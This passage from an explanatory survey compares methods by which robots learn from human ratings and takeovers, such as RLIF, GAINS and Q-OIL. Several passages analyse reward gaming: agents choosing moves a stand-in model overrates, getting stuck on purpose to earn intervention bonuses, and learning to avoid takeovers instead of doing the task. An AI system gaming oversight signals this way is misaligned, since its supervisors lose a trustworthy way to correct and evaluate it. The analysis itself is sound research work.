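The voting version, though, used more than eight hours of ratings for each maze game (50 people at ten minutes each), whereas the other versions used ten minutes per agent. The extra data doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a single model trained on everybody's ratings did worse than voting in the mazes, although it did better at bowling. Voting can remove one person's quirks, but if most of the 50 people share a mistake, the new model learns it too.

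A stand-in also has to rate situations that its teacher never saw. Ratings in these games came about twice a second, so ten minutes produced some 1,200 of them. At the same pace, the stand-in supplies 6,000 more over the next 50 minutes, while the agent is getting better and reaching new places. The agent looks for whatever the stand-in rates highly, so it tends to pick moves that the stand-in overrates. Suppose an agent compares 100 equally poor moves, and the stand-in's predictions are typically off by 0.2 in either direction. The move with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 0.5 on average. The stand-in keeps rating that move highly because the teacher, who would soon have objected, is no longer there.

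### A plate in the way

Suppose the teacher leaves for a week and somebody puts a plate between square 4 and the mark. If the agent's description of the table doesn't include the plate, AMPS keeps choosing the approved push and knocks the cup into the plate all week. A stand-in for the teacher, trained before she left, still predicts praise for that push, though the environment reward may eventually outweigh the prediction if the agent can see that the cup never arrives. An agent that asks for help when progress stalls will notice the problem, but an availability model built on her normal week will direct it to ask her while she is away.

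If the agent can see the plate, the approaches differ more. AMPS treats the blocked square as a new state with no approved actions and starts exploring unsupervised. A stand-in may rate the push as highly as before. A cautious agent with several reward models may hold the cup still if the models disagree about the push, which protects the cup but doesn't find a way round.

None of these studies compares the approaches on the same task, so there is little evidence for choosing between them. An agent could combine them, however, by holding still when its reward models disagree about a move, keeping a list of such moves, and trying them first when the teacher comes back.

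## Interventions, and what it means when nobody steps in

A supervisor who can take over the controls can prevent accidents as well as judge how the arm moves the cup. Suppose a plate lies between square 4 and the mark. The arm pushes the cup to square 4 and keeps pushing towards the plate. The supervisor grabs a joystick, lifts the cup over the plate, sets it on the mark and lets go. The agent can learn from when she took over and how she moved the cup, and also from the earlier pushes, which she did not interrupt.

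The simplest methods use imitation learning, in which the robot learns to copy her movements and uses no other information from her. One well-known method, DAgger, requires an expert to give the right action for every state the robot visits, which is hard to do while the robot is moving. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the person take over when she chooses, and the robot copies only what she does while in control. It then learns how to lift a cup over a plate starting from where she took over, but not how to approach the plate differently. It also copies any clumsiness in how she uses the joystick.

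### Good enough to leave alone

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, also use the moves that a supervisor lets pass, an idea they had first published in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). Their agent gives every action in every state a cost Q(s, a) and takes the action with the lowest cost. A threshold B separates acceptable actions from bad ones. Each takeover adds constraints on these costs:

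- For moves well before the takeover, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- For the last few moves before it, Q(s, a) > B.
- For moves the supervisor made herself, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

During training, the agent's penalty equals the amount by which it breaks a constraint. With B = 0, a push she let pass that currently has a cost of 0.4 adds a penalty of 0.4. Training lowers the cost to zero, after which lowering it further would not reduce the penalty. The agent therefore treats a move she let pass as good enough, but not necessarily as the best one. If she tolerates two routes to the mark, the agent can use either.

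Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to drive round a sharp corner. They counted the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. With their method, the car needed 311 steps of human driving before it consistently avoided collisions. With HG-DAgger it needed only 223, and half as many steps in total, but the final policy weaved from side to side and its steering was 61 per cent jerkier. So with a human supervisor, learning from the moves she let pass made the driving smoother but didn't teach the car to avoid collisions any sooner. In simulation, the method needed less data than HG-DAgger. The human supervisor had instructions to intervene as consistently as possible, which ordinary supervisors may not manage.

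### A penalty for being interrupted

People often notice a mistake more easily than they correct it, as Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF*. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a crash. A car that copied her would learn to brake at the last moment, when it would do better to avoid such situations.

RLIF, short for "reinforcement learning from intervention feedback", uses no environment reward and instead gives the agent −1 for the move just before a takeover and 0 for every other move. Suppose the supervisor always takes over when the arm is about to push the cup from square 4 into the plate, and the push from square 3 gives the cup so much speed that the arm can't stop. With γ = 0.9, the last move before the takeover is worth −1 and the one before it is worth −0.9, even though nobody interrupted that earlier move. The agent therefore learns to approach more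 slowly. The supervisor's moves go into the same pool of data, but the agent doesn't have to copy them.

Everything now depends on when she takes over. Luo and colleagues assume that she compares the robot's action with her own by some standard, which they represent by the Q-values of a reference policy:

P(takeover) = β if Q_ref(s, her action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

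δ is the largest mistake the teacher tolerates, and β is her reliability, for example 0.95. She can judge driving by a much higher standard than her own driving meets.

Under this assumption, the method has a guarantee. Let V* be the value of the best policy on the true task, V_ref the value of her standard and V_exp the value of her own driving. An agent that attracts as few takeovers as possible falls short of the best policy by at most

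min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is how often the agent's action differs from hers or from the standard's, whichever is more often. Suppose the best policy is worth 10, her standard 9 and her own driving 6. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the agent loses at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 compared with the best policy. With the same ε, DAgger's limit is 4 + 0.2 = 4.2, because it depends on how well she drives.

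Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but the theorem compares upper limits on the two losses, so RLIF could still do worse in a particular case. The theorem also requires β above 0.5, and assumes that the teacher's own policy and her standard would both attract as few takeovers as any policy could.

The supervisor in the simulations was a program with adjustable skill at controlling the robot. The table gives scores for turning a pen in a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one, where 100 is a reference expert's score. "Judged" takeovers follow the formula above, while "random" ones happen regardless of what the robot is doing.

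| Task | Supervisor's skill | RLIF, judged | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF far outperformed its unskilled supervisors when they used judgment to decide when to take over. When they took over at random, it lost most of this advantage on the pen and walking tasks. On the hopping task, it still scored 75 with random takeovers by the least skilled supervisor, so good timing can't explain its whole score there. Performance also fell when Luo and colleagues made the supervisor's standard for taking over less accurate.

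The judged takeovers came from the same formula that the guarantee assumes, so these results can't show whether people behave that way. In a more encouraging test with a human operator, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a piece of cloth, with a success rate of 95 per cent.

### The same video, five times

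RLIF puts the whole penalty on one move, so it matters how precisely people time their takeovers. *GAINS* measured this with 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have stepped in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 39 per cent differed by 20 to 50 frames, and 13 per cent by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

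An arm that acts ten times a second makes about three moves in a third of a second, so RLIF would often have penalised a different move after each viewing. But the operators were watching recordings, so they had no robot to protect, and by the second viewing they knew how each video ended. Their timing could be more or less consistent when they supervise a live robot.

GAINS keeps the penalty of −1 for the move before a takeover, and adds a reward of 10 for finishing the task and a penalty of −1 for a safety violation. It estimates a range of possible returns for each action rather than trying to work out which move the person objected to. Two neural networks each produce 25 values, spread from the worst likely return to the best. If people sometimes interrupt a fast push and sometimes let it succeed, the range includes both outcomes, whereas an ordinary Q-value would average them. When GAINS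 updates these estimates, it discards the highest predictions for the next state because they are often too optimistic.

Before each move, the agent draws several candidate actions from its policy and compares them using only the lower part of each action's range of possible returns. Suppose a fast push has ten equally likely returns, of which seven are 10 and three are −1, while a gentle push always returns 6. The fast push has the higher average, 6.7, but the lowest half of its returns averages only 3.4, so the agent chooses the gentle push.

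Depending on the task, GAINS used the lowest 50 or 70 per cent of the range. Raising the cut-off from 70 to 90 per cent increases the fast push's score from 5.3 to 6.3, and the agent switches from the gentle push to the fast one. In the researchers' tests, a cut-off of 90 per cent made learning less efficient, and a cut-off of 10 per cent made the agent so cautious that it learned more slowly.

The range reflects both the supervisor's inconsistency and ordinary luck in the task, and the agent can't separate the two. It also does little to protect against a supervisor who is always late by the same amount, because the penalty then lands on the same wrong move every time and the range stays narrow. Late penalties often do limited harm, because learning passes them back to earlier moves. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in GAINS, a mistake that makes a penalty unavoidable five moves later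 still has its value lowered by about 0.86 points. A late penalty does more harm when the robot has already begun to correct itself before the supervisor steps in, because the penalty then falls on the correction.

### GAINS against RLIF

The researchers compared GAINS with RLIF and other methods on four simulated tasks. GAINS arranged boxes correctly in 94 per cent of trials, 44 percentage points more than RLIF, and was also clearly the best at straightening a rope. On two easier tasks, a method that relies more on imitation did about as well. When the researchers disturbed the robot's movements during testing, GAINS recovered and finished the task 80 per cent of the time on average.

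The researchers gave RLIF the success and safety rewards too, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But in these simulations, people decided when to take over and trained programs made the corrections. For the boxes and the rope, the researchers had trained those programs with GAINS, which may have favoured GAINS on the two tasks where it did best.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from coping with inconsistent timing, because no experiment compared consistent timing with inconsistent timing. On the box task, removing the cautious choice of actions lowered the success rate by 13.4 per cent and added 28 safety violations on average. GAINS also lets prediction errors count in full up to 10 points, the size of the success reward, instead of the usual 1. Removing this change lowered the success rate more, by 30.7 per cent.

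On real robots, people decided when to step in and also supplied the corrections. One robot had to pick up a spoon and another had to insert a USB plug. GAINS reached a success rate of over 90 per cent within 35 to 60 minutes, and its final attempts were shorter than the human demonstrations. RLIF did poorly with the plug. The researchers suggest that the operator's view was partly blocked, which made takeovers late or inaccurate. These results come from three runs per method, with success measured over the ten most recent training attempts.

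### When progress stalls

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over from a robot. Eight participants supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a separate agent to do it well and used that agent's value estimates to assess every moment of the recordings. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, which contradicts RLIF's formula. People stepped in after the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal or had started moving away from it. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) similarly notes that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a difficult part of the task, and hand back control once it is past that part.

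Stalled progress is still a weak predictor of takeovers. A model that predicts a takeover whenever progress stalls caught 61 per cent of them, but only 17.5 per cent of its predictions were right. A model based on the quality of single actions caught 45 per cent, and 11 per cent of its predictions were right. The participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the finding partly reflects the instructions. Nothing could break in the simulation, so people may react more to single dangerous moves when a real cup is near the edge of a table.

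The corrections were often poor. About 83 per cent of takeovers made slower progress than the trained agent would have, and 30 per cent moved the robot further from success. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a person's moves as worth exploring, without assuming they are right. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus b to every move made under human control.

A bonus like this could teach the robot to get stuck on purpose. With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a rescue that lasts ten moves would add about 2.9 points to the value of the move that provoked it, while finishing the task earns only 1. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two sets of values. Q_task learns only from the environment reward. Q_opt includes the bonus but takes the value of the next state from Q_task:

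Q_opt(s, a) ← r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The agent chooses its moves using Q_opt, so the bonus makes the person's moves more attractive but doesn't pass back to the moves before them. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less effect. The agent also imitates the corrections slightly.

In a test of six methods with four human supervisors and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did best, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. When two real robot arms had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a bag, Q-OIL succeeded in half of the trials. The strongest competing method never completed the task, although humans controlled the arms for more of its training.

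### How long a correction stays right

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, assume that a correction stays right for several steps. Their method predicts where the agent will go if it keeps repeating its current action, and shows the supervisor that path. If she takes over, the agent records her action as better than its own in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states.

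With L = 3, one takeover near the plate gives the agent four examples of when to lift the cup instead of pushing it. A larger L covers more dangerous states but makes the assumption less reliable. Far enough ahead, the cup would already be jammed against the plate, and the arm might have to pull back before lifting. The forecast also lets a slow supervisor react to a predicted collision before it happens.

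Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, assume that the person's action is better than the one it replaced, but check this against the agent's own values. During training, the program adjusts the weight of each comparison towards

σ( Q(s, her action) − Q(s, robot's current action) )

where σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. As the robot's own action improves, her correction loses influence. The check is fairly gentle, however. Finishing a task earns 1 point, so the two values should differ by roughly 1 at most, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. Even a correction that looks useless to the agent retains about a quarter of the full weight.

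Another response to uncertain timing is to spread the blame across several moves. In *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns to rank up to ten moves before each takeover, or one second at the robot's pace, below an action based on successful human examples. The exact moment of the takeover then matters less, but any good moves among the ten also lose value.

The methods treat the same takeover quite differently:

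| Method | The person's own actions | The moves before a takeover | Moves that nobody interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Right, so copy them | Ignored | Ignored |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Right, so copy them | The last few were bad | Good enough |
| RLIF | May be poor | The last one was bad | Best possible reward |
| GAINS | May be poor | The last one was bad, but the timing varies | No penalty for interruption |
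| Predictive Preference Learning | Right for the next L steps too | Ignored | No label |
| OHP-RL | Better than the robot's, if its values agree | Ignored | Little or no human guidance |
| Q-OIL | Worth exploring | No penalty | No bonus |
| ReF-HIL | Useful, but open to improvement | Up to ten were worse than a reference | No label |

### If she wasn't paying attention

In RLIF, a move that nobody interrupts earns the best possible reward. Whether that reward is justified depends on how many mistakes the supervisor catches. If she interrupts 95 per cent of bad moves and 5 per cent of good ones, a good move is 19 times as likely as a bad one to pass uninterrupted (0.95/0.05). If she is distracted half the time, she interrupts only 47.5 per cent of bad moves and 2.5 per cent of good ones, and a good move is only about 1.9 times as likely to pass (0.975/0.525). If she trusts the robot so much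 that she interrupts bad moves no more often than good ones, the agent can learn nothing from the lack of an interruption. As with silence after a move, the agent needs to know the teacher's habits to interpret it.

Random distraction may only slow RLIF down. In the example, the agent still loses 0.475 points on average for a bad move and 0.025 for a good one, so it can learn which is better. Distraction that follows a pattern is more harmful. If the supervisor always looks away when the arm reaches the far end of the table, the agent learns that anything is acceptable there.

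Overtrust is hard to detect because it looks like progress. After a run of good attempts, a supervisor may relax and take over less often, so the agent receives fewer penalties. Luo and colleagues, *GAINS* and Teegavarapu and colleagues all report fewer takeovers as a sign of better learning or less human effort. They also measure how often the robot completes its task, which guards against mistaking overtrust for progress as long as that measure doesn't depend on the same supervisor.

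If a supervisor is slow to take over, the agent can label a mistake as acceptable. Suppose the arm makes ten moves a second and, as in the model car experiment, the agent labels the last 15 moves before a takeover as bad. If the supervisor takes over two seconds after a mistake, the mistake is 20 moves back, so the agent labels it as good enough.

Even an attentive supervisor may leave a useless robot alone if she steps in only to prevent damage. An arm that never touches the cup would then get a perfect score from RLIF. Something similar may have happened in a GAINS simulation where the robot had to open a cabinet. With its original rewards, RLIF at first did about as well as the version that also received success rewards, but after about 3,000 training steps it quickly got worse. The researchers attribute the decline to RLIF having mainly learned to avoid takeovers. They had also limited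 operators to five takeovers per attempt. After the fifth, the operator had to leave the robot alone whatever it did, and RLIF would still have counted every remaining move as faultless.

None of the main experiments on Expert Intervention Learning, RLIF, GAINS or Q-OIL tested a distracted or overtrusting person. Spencer and colleagues ran the closest test, in which they made a simulated supervisor increasingly tolerant. When the supervisor almost never intervened, the agent failed to learn. In another of their simulations, the supervisor judged similar-looking states inconsistently and let some bad ones pass. The agent learned quickly at first, then stopped improving. GAINS measured how much people's timing varies, but not how many mistakes they miss.

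In the Q-OIL recordings, people did not take over at more than four in five of the moments when the progress model predicted they would, which suggests that they let many doubtful moments pass. They may have approved, been waiting to see whether the robot would recover, or not noticed. To find out, researchers could make a simulated robot commit planned mistakes at known times and count how many a supervisor catches in the first ten minutes and after an hour. The agent could then use that catch rate to decide how much to infer from each move that nobody interrupts.
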